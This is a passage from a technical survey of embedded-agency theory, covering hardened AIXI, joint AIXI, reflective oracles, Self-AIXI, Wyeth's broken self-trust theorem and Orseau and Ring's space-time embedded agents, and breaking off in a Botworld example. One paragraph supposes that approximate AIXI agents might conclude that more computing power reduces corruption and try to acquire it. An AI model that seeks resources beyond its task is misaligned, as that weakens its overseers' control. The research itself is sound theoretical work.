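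Another commenter, dankane, imagined AIXI doing the experiment itself. AIXI notices a computer called BRAIN whose outputs always match its own, and makes a small change to BRAIN, intending the outputs to differ at a moment when nothing is at stake. Plain AIXI might learn nothing from this, because if the change alters the choice before AIXI records it, BRAIN's output and AIXI's record still match. Hardened AIXI would recalculate its choice and see the difference.

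Xia's magnet test relied on the agent noticing that its arm had slowed down, but hardened AIXI can also learn about faults in the circuit that makes its choices. It doesn't need a supervisor to punish it for approaching a hazard, so it can learn about dangers the supervisor has overlooked. It still has to predict those dangers from physics, and could fail to predict damage that follows no rule it has learned.

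The agent could also take this lesson too far. The same circuits produce the robot's actions whether or not anyone tampers with them. An agent that understands this might conclude that physics determines everything it does and that its choices never have an effect. It would then have no reason to prefer one action to another.

Wyeth expects the evidence to count against this conclusion. When nobody is interfering, the recalculated action always matches the visible one, while a physical model of the circuits will sometimes predict the wrong action. If the physical model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to each action that occurs, 1,000 actions favour the hypothesis that choices matter by about 23,000 to 1. The physical model predicts better during tampering, so the agent learns to rely on it only then, which Wyeth summarises by saying that hardened AIXI believes it has free will exactly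 when it does.

This argument works because AIXI can't perfectly predict the machine that runs it. A model that predicted every action correctly would do as well as the recalculation, and which of the two hypotheses AIXI favored would depend on their starting weights. Exact AIXI is too hard to compute for any program in its class to predict it perfectly, but a real machine could be much easier to predict. Wyeth presents the whole argument about tampering informally, and thinks it is well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI.

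### What hardened AIXI still has to trust

Hardened AIXI can doubt that its actions were carried out as chosen, but it needs three other things to go right.

The agent can only learn a corruption function that some program can compute or approximate. This condition is mild, because random bit flips satisfy it if their probabilities are computable, and other agents could not learn a fault with no computable pattern either.

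It also needs its stored percepts to be true. Suppose the robot has worked in the hot room for three hours without a swap, and a memory fault then changes its first reward from 1 to 0. When it recalculates, it finds that it would have ruled out reliable turns after the first hour and moved to the storeroom. The rest of its percepts come from the hot room, so it has to conclude that something took it there against its choice, although its actions were never corrupted. Plain AIXI would also draw a false conclusion from the altered reward, but it would still know from its stored actions which room it had been in.

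The assumption is especially doubtful for the robot that motivated the design, because radiation that flips bits in the circuit that chooses actions can also flip bits in memory. It also conflicts with Orseau and Ring's memory check, which can prove a history false only if the agent always does what it chooses. Hardened AIXI treats a mismatch between its stored and recalculated actions as a sign that something altered its actions. An agent that allowed for both altered actions and altered memory could not tell from the mismatch alone which had occurred.

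Finally, the agent must recalculate without error. In the theorem, the fault changes the action after the policy has chosen it and never damages the policy itself. Temporary radiation damage may fit this description if the robot recalculates after leaving the room, but permanent damage to the program does not. Suppose a fault reverses the robot's rule, so that it now chooses right wherever it used to choose left. When it recalculates its past choices with the damaged rule, it concludes that years of correct left turns were corrupted and that its mistaken right turns are correct.

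Hardened AIXI therefore still trusts its stored percepts and the program that recalculates its actions. Plain AIXI trusts these too, but hardened AIXI relies on them more because it uses them to reconstruct all its past actions.

Wyeth does not claim to have solved every problem of embeddedness. Hardened AIXI learns that it is part of the world only from what happens to its own performance. It might see that computers exist and never consider that it runs on one, though Wyeth isn't sure of this and can't think of a case where it would matter. It also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular kind of observer. He doesn't know whether this is a practical problem or only a philosophical one.

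A real machine has limited computing power, so it could recalculate only an approximation of AIXI's choices. More computing power would improve the approximation, and after an upgrade the agent might disagree with many of its earlier actions and treat them as corrupted. Wyeth thinks some approximate agents might then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and try to get more of it. He has not been able to prove this, because the approximations may not converge stably.

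The effects of upgrades may also be harder for the agent to predict than those of damage. An agent that has seen a magnet spoil its choices can predict that a stronger magnet will spoil more of them. But it might already need ten times its computing power to predict what it would choose with that much. Wyeth agrees that improvements may be harder for the agent to understand than losses, and considers it an open question whether the agent can pursue more computing power.

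## Agents that predict their own behaviour

AIXI plans its actions without predicting them, but people do both. Someone who plans to eat one biscuit may expect to finish the packet, and so decide not to buy it. An agent that reasoned like this would stay out of a room where it tends to act badly. It would need to have hypotheses about its own behaviour and use them when deciding what to do. Hardened AIXI has hypotheses about how the world alters its choices, but it still plans the choices themselves rather than predicting them.

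### Treating actions as data

The obvious method is to stop distinguishing actions from percepts. An agent's history is a single string of symbols, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and the universal prior can predict any such string. Each hypothesis is then a program that produces the whole string, including the agent's actions. Wyeth recalls being convinced, early in his work with Hutter, that this solved the problem. The two later analysed the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI.

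Joint AIXI predicts the next percept by averaging over these programs:

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\nu\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

The second formula gives the weight of program $\nu$ after the agent has acted. It includes the probability that $\nu$ assigned to the agent's actions, a factor that cancels out of AIXI's own rule. If joint AIXI's record shows that it unplugged its camera yesterday, this increases the weight of programs in which an electrical surge damaged its decision-making.

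Wyeth and Hutter studied this predictor in a very simple environment, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same bit as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never converges to this rule. Their proof adapts an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a string.

On such a sequence, the probability of the correct echo infinitely often falls below some fixed level less than 1. If that level were 0.9, after 132 such steps the predictor would have given the echoes so far a combined probability of less than one in a million, and this probability would keep falling towards zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture can't fail in this way because it contains a program that echoes every action, so the combined probability it gives the echoes never drops below that program's starting weight.

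Joint AIXI learns the rule if it rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever actions the agent takes.

Together, the two results show that the lost probability goes to the shortfall, the probability that the string stops. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong echoes, so the wrong echo's probability must become negligible even before rescaling. If the shortfall is the agent's estimate of its own death, as Martin and colleagues propose, then joint AIXI predicts the right bit conditional on surviving, but repeatedly assigns a non-negligible probability to dying first.

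In both theorems, an adversary chooses the actions. The action sequences that cause trouble must be uncomputable. Joint AIXI's own actions are also uncomputable, but nobody has shown that it would ever produce one of these sequences. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well when it chooses its own actions. They also leave open whether rescaling works in environments that involve chance, though they think it unlikely.

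Even a joint AIXI that predicted perfectly would not use its predictions of its own behaviour when planning, because, like AIXI, it plans by picking the best action at every later step. It could learn that it often knocks over drums in the radioactive room and still go in, planning not to knock any over.

### The missing grain of truth

Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its class, so no program in the class describes how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case.

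The usual guarantee for Bayesian prediction requires the mixture to include a program for the process that really generates the history. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. If that program has a starting weight of $w$, the mixture gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability. With $w = 2^{-20}$, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true process by at most 20 bits over the agent's whole life. Because this excess is bounded, the mixture's predictions must converge on the true ones.

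Adding the agent's policy to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the new hypothesis changes the agent's predictions. This can change its best policy, and the new policy may again be missing from the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this loop for two agents that model each other, and concludes that the class must already contain the best policies for agents that use it.

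*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies that contains a best reply to any belief about which of them the other player follows. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in the current round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class.

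### Questions an oracle can answer about itself

A class that contains all computable worlds as well as the agent requires a stronger tool. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. The best-known kind determines whether a given program will ever halt. It could help an agent predict ordinary programs, but not machines that use the same oracle, including the agent itself.

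*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that can answer questions about the same machines that query it. A machine can query whether machine $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer 1 if the true probability is above $p$ and 0 if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle about whether $M$ will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $M$ returns 1 with probability $1-q$.

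- If $q$ is below 1/2, $M$ returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes $q$ equal to 1.
- If $q$ is above 1/2, $M$ returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes $q$ equal to 0.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, $M$ returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. If $M$ queried the oracle about a probability of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that $M$ returned 1 with probability 0.3. Another machine can find $M$'s probability of returning 1 to any desired precision by querying the oracle repeatedly, halving the range of possible values of $p$ each time.

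Some machines run for ever without returning anything. The oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, so the predictions of an agent that uses it add up to 1, leaving no shortfall to serve as an estimate of the agent's chance of dying. Such an agent can expect to die only if some of its hypotheses describe death explicitly, for example as a percept that repeats for ever.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues showed that one of them is limit-computable, so a program can approximate it. In a one-shot game, agents that use a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many games have several equilibria, and more than one oracle can satisfy the rules. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for each equilibrium, some oracle leads the agents to play it.

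### From reflective AIXI to Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI extends AIXI's hypothesis class to include every environment that a machine with the oracle can generate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a machine with the oracle can also compute this agent's best policy. A world that contains other reflective AIXIs is therefore in the class, and the agent can learn to predict them.

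It would still go back into the radioactive room, as AIXI would, because it treats its future choices as settled even with a larger hypothesis class.

Self-AIXI predicts its future choices instead. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), give it two mixtures, $\xi$ over environments and $\zeta$ over policies it might be following. It learns about the environment from its percepts and about its policy from its actions. It then chooses

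$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_{a_t}Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a_t)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the return it expects if it takes $a_t$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It optimises only the present action.

This is enough for the robot that earns 1 for turning left in the hot room, where radiation swaps 30 per cent of its turns, or 0.8 in the storeroom. Suppose Self-AIXI thinks its policy in the hot room is equally likely to be one that always turns left or one that does so only 70 per cent of the time. It goes in, and its record shows left, left and right. The right turn rules out the first policy, so it now expects 0.7 per hour from the hot room and moves to the storeroom. Plain AIXI went back in after the same three turns. Self-AIXI doesn't need to recalculate its past choices, because it accepts that it turned right and expects to do so again.

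Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI as an idealised version of the method used by systems such as MuZero, which learned to play board games. These systems search for good moves and then train a network to predict the results of the search. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions as they improve, and these better predictions help it choose the next action. A computable approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three of five test environments and matched it in the other two.

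Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions, one of which is that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. They don't give a class that satisfies this assumption, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used reflective oracles to give one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

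They also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". At any point, there is a gap between the return the agent could get and the return it will get. The assumption limits how much larger this gap can be after another action than after the one the agent takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap can be at most about 11 per cent larger on average. Catt and colleagues find this plausible except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it nearly assumes the conclusion, since an agent has no evidence about how well it would behave after actions it never takes.

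### One model for the agent and the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them in hypotheses called "universes". Each universe describes the agent and its surroundings together, and the agent uses both its actions and its percepts to update its belief in each one.

Suppose the robot carries photographic film into an unfamiliar room. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of radiation, which would spoil the film and make 30 per cent of its turns go wrong. Without radiation, 1 per cent would go wrong. The robot then makes a wrong turn. The universe with radiation now has weight 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the one without has weight 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the probability of radiation rises to 77 per cent, and the robot has reason to save the film. If it kept separate beliefs about its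 policy and about radiation, it would expect more wrong turns but still put the chance of spoiled film at 10 per cent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats the difference between separate and joint models as fundamental, but Wyeth argues that it matters little when both agents have a full reflective hypothesis class. An environment in Self-AIXI's class can take past actions into account, so one of its hypotheses may be that spoiled film tends to follow wrong turns. He shows that the separate and joint mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. On his account, Self-AIXI can learn that it is part of the world, and an agent with a joint model can learn that it isn't. The choice of model affects which explanations start with more weight, and so how quickly the agent learns.

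An agent with a joint model can also treat its own choice as evidence about what a copy of itself will choose. In one round of the cooperation game against an exact copy, it can therefore expect the copy to cooperate if it does. A Cartesian agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, so it defects.

The paper describes several agents that use such a model. One plans every later step optimally and ignores its predictions about itself, so it has the same blind spot as joint AIXI. Another, the one-step planner, chooses only its present action and relies on its self-model to predict the rest. Intermediate planners assume they control their actions for $k$ steps and then rely on the self-model. The paper gives these agents a grain of truth by using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about programs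 that use the predictor itself.

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI is a close relative of the one-step planner. It combines a reflective oracle with a universal mixture $\xi$ over joint histories, and it picks the action with the highest expected return given its record:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})\in\arg\max_{a_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t}a_t\Big]$$

The expectation covers its own later actions as well as the world's responses.

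| Agent | Beliefs about its own actions | Expected later actions | What it can doubt about its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | None | The best at every step | Nothing |
| Joint AIXI | Part of its beliefs about the world | The best at every step | Why it acted as it did |
| Self-AIXI | Separate from its beliefs about the world | Those it predicts | Whether it will act well later |
| One-step embedded planner, self-reflective AIXI | Part of their beliefs about the world | Those they predict | Whether they will act well later, and what might stop them |

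### Learning from accidents

Self-reflective AIXI learns to predict the course of events it actually experiences, as long as a machine with the oracle can compute the environment, the agent's policy and any fault that alters its actions. This doesn't tell it what would follow an action it never takes. Wyeth therefore adds the assumption that the fault gives every action at least some fixed chance of occurring at every step. The agent's estimates then converge on the truth:

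$$Q_{\xi}(h_{<t},a_t)\;\to\;Q^{f\circ\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t},a_t)$$

The right side is the actual return if $a_t$ happens now and the agent then behaves as its faulty hardware makes it behave. In the long run, the agent chooses an action close to the best available, given the mistakes it will make later.

Accidents help because they let the agent test predictions it would otherwise never test. Suppose every action has at least a 1 per cent chance of occurring. By a bound that Kim and Lee use, the error in the agent's predictions after any one action is at most 200 times its overall error. The overall error tends to zero, so the error after each action does too. If an action never occurred, nothing would limit the error in the agent's predictions about its results. Wyeth admits that he is "smuggling in a free exploration rate".

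Kim and Lee make Self-AIXI explore by having it pick a random action with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise take the action it thinks best. They prove that this agent eventually comes close to optimal behaviour if it has a grain of truth, and they don't need to assume that it is sensible off-policy.

Kim and Lee's proof starts with the one-step gap, which is how much the agent could gain by changing only its present action. Random exploration makes the agent's predictions become accurate even along courses of action it rarely follows, so the gap shrinks there too, to at most $2\tau$, which is due to the exploration itself. Adding up these gaps over future steps, with later steps discounted, bounds the agent's total loss in the long run at about $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent explores once in 1,000 steps ($\tau = 0.001$) and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, it loses at most about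 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This guarantee compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position. If a random action drops the robot down a shaft where nothing it does makes any difference, its behaviour there counts as optimal. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents which meet strong standards of this kind are certain to die eventually, and they chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI partly for that reason.

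### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates how self-doubt can harm an agent with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink, and it isn't certain that it will choose to swim.

Let reaching the other island be worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. A one-step planner jumps only if it thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to swim. If it puts the chance at 40 per cent, it stays ashore, so it never sees what it would do in the water and its estimate never changes. Yet if it fell in, it would swim, because it would see that swimming is better than sinking.

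Ordinary AIXI can get stuck in a similar way at the edge of a cliff, and Leike and colleagues point out that a grain of truth doesn't prevent this kind of caution. In the island example, though, the agent knows all about the water and is cautious only because of what it might decide next.

A planner that assumes it controls its actions for two steps does not have this problem. It plans to jump and then swim, and it does both. But the same planner fails in the hot room example because it keeps going back into the room, planning to turn left once it is there. In both cases, the agent makes one choice now and another a moment later, and the outcome depends on whether it can rely on the second choice.

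An agent could avoid both mistakes if it learned when to trust itself. A robot whose turns had gone wrong only in the hot room could expect to act well in the storeroom. The swimmer has no such record, so unless an accident puts it in the water, it has to rely on its starting beliefs and on how it has behaved elsewhere.

### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to show that an agent could start with enough trust in itself to avoid the swimmer's mistake, yet still learn from experience that its actions sometimes fail. He proposed the following theorem. Let the true environment $\psi$ be deterministic. For any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that if

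$$\xi\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

then self-reflective AIXI comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return. The condition means that the agent starts out at least $1-\delta$ sure of the true environment and of its own decision rule, $\pi_S$. It doesn't have to assume that the rule is a good one. The idea was that an agent that makes the best choice at each step, and expects to keep doing so, should do nearly as well as one that plans its whole life.

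Wyeth has since marked the theorem as "currently broken" and doubts that it is true as stated. One step of the proof assumes that the agent's estimates come from choosing the best action at every later time step, but the agent can underestimate the value of actions it would not take under its own rule.

The islands example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it follows its own rule, under which it always swims once it is in the water. It assigns the other 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it jumps and then sinks. Before it can decide whether to jump, it has to work out what a jump would reveal about itself. That depends on what it does on the shore under its rule, and there are three consistent answers to that question.

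| What its rule does on the shore | Chance that it swims, given that it has jumped | Expected value of jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 0% | 0 |
| Always jumps | 99% | 0.99 |
| Jumps about 1% of the time | 50% | 0.5 |

In the first row, the agent's rule is never to jump, so a jump would prove that it wasn't following its rule. That would leave only the 1 per cent hypothesis, in which the agent drowns. It therefore stays on the shore, as its rule predicts, and gets 0.5 when it could have had 1. It would stay even if it were 99.9999 per cent sure of its rule, because a jump would still prove that it wasn't following it.

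In the second row, the agent expects to jump, so jumping is no evidence against its rule, and it crosses safely. In the third row, the two choices have equal value, and the oracle can randomize its answer in a way that keeps them equal.

Different oracles can produce different rows, so one possible fix is to choose the oracle. Wyeth suggests that the theorem might hold with "cooperative" oracles. In this example, a cooperative oracle would have to select the second row. He hasn't yet studied how agents behave with one.

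Accidents could also solve the problem. If the agent's rule jumped by accident 2 per cent of the time, a jump would be about twice as likely to come from the rule as from the hypothesis in which the agent drowns. Jumping would then be worth more than staying, so the agent would jump on purpose. At 0.1 per cent, accidents would be too rare to change the agent's decision at the start, and it would have to wait for one to happen. Kim and Lee's result covers this kind of case. Their agent gets close to optimal behaviour after enough random actions, whereas Wyeth wanted an agent that behaves well from the start because it trusts itself.

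The agent's own random choices could also undermine any such trust. Suppose two buttons are always equally good and the agent picks between them by tossing a coin. If it presses left ten times in a row, the hypothesis that it always presses left gains a factor of 1,024 over the true one. For this reason, Wyeth's claim that the agent stays near-optimal forever requires a single best action at every step.

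Wyeth also asks what would happen if a self-reflective agent read its own source code and became almost certain of its next action. It would never have to divide by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history some probability. But its beliefs could still fail to be sensible, as the first row shows. When an action is very unlikely, the agent's predictions about what would follow it can depend entirely on hypotheses that the agent otherwise considers absurd.

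### Worlds that tamper with memory

A reflective hypothesis class contains every world that a machine with the oracle can generate. In some of those worlds, something rewrites the memory of an agent exactly like the one using the class. This suggests that a reflective agent can doubt its memory as well as its actions.

This holds for future tampering if the agent also relies on its self-model. Suppose a robot has put 99 of 100 letters into envelopes, and a device in the next room would add a false record of the hundredth. Self-reflective AIXI can have a hypothesis in which it enters the room, comes out believing that it has finished, and stops. If it earns its reward only when all the letters are in their envelopes, it has a reason to stay out. AIXI has no such reason, because it assumes that its later choices will be optimal.

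The argument is weaker if something has already changed the agent's record. The agent still begins with its stored history and keeps the programs that could have produced it. One of these programs can produce the false record in a roundabout way, by simulating the agent's whole life up to the present, including the tampering, and then printing it. Such a program fits the false record and also contains the true past, so it can predict what the agent will see next.

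But the program has to specify the step at which it stops simulating and starts printing. Specifying a typical step around the millionth takes about 20 bits, which divides the program's weight by about a million. If something later alters another old entry, the program has already printed the original version, so the agent must discard that program in favour of one with a later stopping point. No single program stays correct, and a grain of truth no longer guarantees that the agent's predictions converge, because that guarantee holds only if old entries never change. The agent's doubt then depends on how much weight it gives to each time step, as it did for Orseau and Ring's agents.

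An agent that predicts itself may mistake a memory fault for a bad choice, because the hypothesis that it acts badly is usually much shorter than one that describes the fault. Suppose the radiation has gone from the hot room and every turn now works. A memory fault changes one entry from a left turn that earned 1 to a right turn that earned 0. Self-AIXI, considering the same two policies as before, concludes that it turns the wrong way 30 per cent of the time. It moves to the storeroom and earns 0.8 per hour, when it could have earned 1 by staying.

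## Agents computed by their environment

In nearly all the models so far, a machine outside the world computes the agent's choice. A fault can change the memory the machine receives or the action it outputs, but the machine always calculates correctly. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes this machine in two stages. In the first, the environment can rewrite the agent's program, and in the second it also runs the program.

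### The environment returns the next program

The starting point is bounded optimality, a definition of a good agent that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1995. Under this definition, the best agent for a particular computer is the program, out of all those it could run, that does best on average over a set of environments. Each program gets a fixed amount of computing time per step, such as a hundredth of a second. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, the computer takes a default action. Exact AIXI would fail this test because it would calculate forever and never choose an action.

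In the first stage of Orseau and Ring's model, the agent's program and memory form a single bit string, $\pi_t$, which the environment can read and change. At each step, the current program outputs a proposed successor, $\pi'_t$. The environment receives the proposal and returns $\pi_{t+1}$, the program that actually runs next. Orseau and Ring call this agent space-embedded because it shares its storage with the environment.

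Suppose a robot is putting letters into envelopes, and its program proposes a successor that differs only in recording a 99th letter. The environment might return that successor unchanged, or it might add a new camera image, change the 99 to 100, or replace the rule for choosing envelopes. Actions and percepts no longer need separate channels, because the agent acts by writing and perceives through what the environment writes back.

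Let $h$ be the record of everything the two sides have written so far. The value of the current program is then

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},\,h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})\big]$$

The first sum averages over the proposals the program might make, and the second over what the environment might return. The probabilities $\rho$ come from the designers' beliefs about the world. The score $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The last term is the value of whatever program the environment returned, whereas AIXI's formula assumes that the best choices will follow. A program that is likely to be damaged therefore has a lower value.

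Faults and improvements in the agent's memory and code are both ordinary possibilities under $\rho$. A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that engineers will give it new sensors or faster code. AIXI can't, and according to Orseau and Ring, neither can the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The model still includes a separate machine of unlimited power that works out each program's output and can't fail.

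An environment that can read an agent's program can base rewards on the program itself instead of its behaviour. For every program, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other program 1. A second program that differed only in an unused line could therefore get 1 at every step. An agent that worked out why it was getting 0 would still get 0. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

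The definition only requires a program to be best on average, which this result doesn't rule out. If $\rho$ favours simple environments, an environment that singles out a long and complicated program will usually have little weight, because it has to contain a description of that program.

### The environment runs the program

The second stage removes the separate machine. The agent becomes a set of bits that the environment processes by the same rules as everything else. Orseau and Ring describe a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent, and the environment uses that tape as ordinary working memory. The model no longer needs a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The agent's actions can also improve or impair the device that runs it.

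The environment now produces the proposals as well as the replies, so the two sums merge into one:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

In this equation, the designers choose the initial string $\pi_1$ and $\rho$ gives the probability of everything after that, so no term represents a choice by the agent. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains the strings of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Without this limit, the best initial string might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the first step, so the agent can grow afterwards.

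Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which a fixed rule works out each cell's next state from its neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. It scores 1 for every step at which the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. If the square is large enough, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

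The boundary between this agent and its environment may soon blur or disappear. The heart can drift away from the original cells, and after the first step $\pi_t$ is only the part of the grid, possibly all of it, that the designers use to calculate the score. Similarly, the letter robot's designers could base its score on the envelopes instead of its memory, so that a false record of the hundredth letter would not raise its score.

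### Caution without self-doubt

A space-time-embedded agent doesn't have to contain its own score or any beliefs about itself. Orseau and Ring say that the only genuine choice is made by the programmers who write the initial program, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. Their definition avoids the need for a theory of self-reference, which might seem necessary because an agent that calculates the results of its actions also changes the world by calculating. The definition evaluates how well each program would do and selects the best, and that program "may, or may not" deal with self-reference.

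Suppose designers must choose between two machines (the numbers are invented). The first has one processor. The second has three, which do the same job and take a majority vote. The processors fail independently, and the part that counts the votes never fails. A correct result earns a reward of 1 with the first machine and 5 per cent less with the second.

| Chance that a processor gets a job wrong | Value of one processor | Value of three that vote |
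|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 6% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Designers build the voting machine if they expect a 10 per cent error rate and the single processor if they expect 1 per cent. The voting machine guards against hardware faults without having a hypothesis that its hardware is faulty. The single processor cannot find out if its designers' estimate is wrong. If the designers were unsure of the rate and the machine had years of work ahead, the best program might measure its own errors and adapt. The machine would then have something like a belief about its hardware, but only because such a belief improves its performance under $\rho$.

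In this model, any part of the agent can fail, including the computer that runs it. The model relies on the designers' beliefs, their choice of score, and the assumption that the machine starts with the program they selected.

### Does the model assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the final model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. Wyeth expands on this objection in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. He expects the best initial bits to depend on the kind of computer the universe resembles, so the best agent for the Game of Life probably looks nothing like the best one for a Turing machine. He also doesn't expect any guarantee that the best program overall would learn to do well in our universe, since it may not even run here.

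The model doesn't seem to have inspired any algorithms, either. The closest thing Wyeth can find is evolutionary search in a physics simulator, which tests whole designs and keeps the ones that work. But the simulator never quite matches the world, and he thinks these methods have fallen well behind the best ones.

The best thing to build may not be intelligent at all. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth remarks that if the world is about to flood, it may be a boat. When outcomes are averaged over all universes, it may be best to build nothing.

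Some of this is less damaging than it sounds. Orseau and Ring suggest that $\rho$ could be a universal prior combined with everything the designers know, or simply an accurate model of the real world, so designers need not average over all universes with no knowledge of their own. Whether three processors are better than one depends on physics, so a definition of good design should give different answers in different worlds. If the designers care only about surviving a flood, a boat is the right answer. Orseau and Ring also concede that their model makes an agent's actions harder to reason about than Russell's does, and that we know far too little about $\rho$.

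That last concession makes the model unhelpful for studying self-doubt. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that $\rho$ already contains our beliefs about the world, so we learn little from the model about how an agent inside the world should form its own. The voting example has the same gap, since someone must supply the error rate on which the design is based.

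### Reasoning from inside the world

Soares wants an agent that works out for itself what kind of universe is running it, a problem he calls naturalized induction. Solomonoff's version of induction, in which the predictor is outside its environment, has a precise definition. A predictor's score depends on how much probability it gave to each observation that occurred, across every computable environment, with simpler environments given more weight.

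None of these steps carries over easily. Most computable environments don't contain the predictor, and nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for an environment to contain one. Once the predictor can act on the world, it is also unclear whether it should score higher for building better sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict. It isn't obvious how to measure the simplicity of a possible reality if the true physics might not be computable.

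An agent inside the world, like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, is also too small to model the world in full. It has to be uncertain about the results of calculations it could never finish, and in 2015 Soares knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty.

His second problem, naturalized interaction, is to choose actions from inside the world. He illustrates it with the Heating Up game, in which the calculation needed to crack open the box of prizes gives off heat that can destroy the prizes.

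Hutter's framework can't express this game, because the environment receives only the agent's actions, not the calculations behind them. It is also hard to say what else the agent could have done, because a deterministic agent in a deterministic world only ever does one thing. Soares knew of no agreed way to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Wyeth's answer, that an approximation of AIXI could learn which calculations are followed by heat, works only for an agent that can choose its calculations. AIXI*tl* can't stop to cool down, because it runs every program in its class at every step. For an agent that can choose, a calculation is another action and heat is another percept, so it could master the game without ever suspecting that its hardware had made a mistake. Heating Up therefore shows that AIXI's model lacks a channel, but not what an agent needs to doubt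 its own reasoning.

### A robot that can't rewrite itself

Soares devised a sharper case in Botworld, a simulated grid world whose robots can inspect one another's programs. Two robots, Rob and Omega, carry cargo worth $1 and $100 respectively. The game lasts five steps, and Rob's score is the value of the cargo in its home square at the end. Omega will drop its cargo if it can verify that Rob is about to drop its own. To check, Omega reads the first eight of Rob's registers, the memory slots that hold Rob's program. These must contain a short program, in a fixed form, that drops the cargo and then waits.

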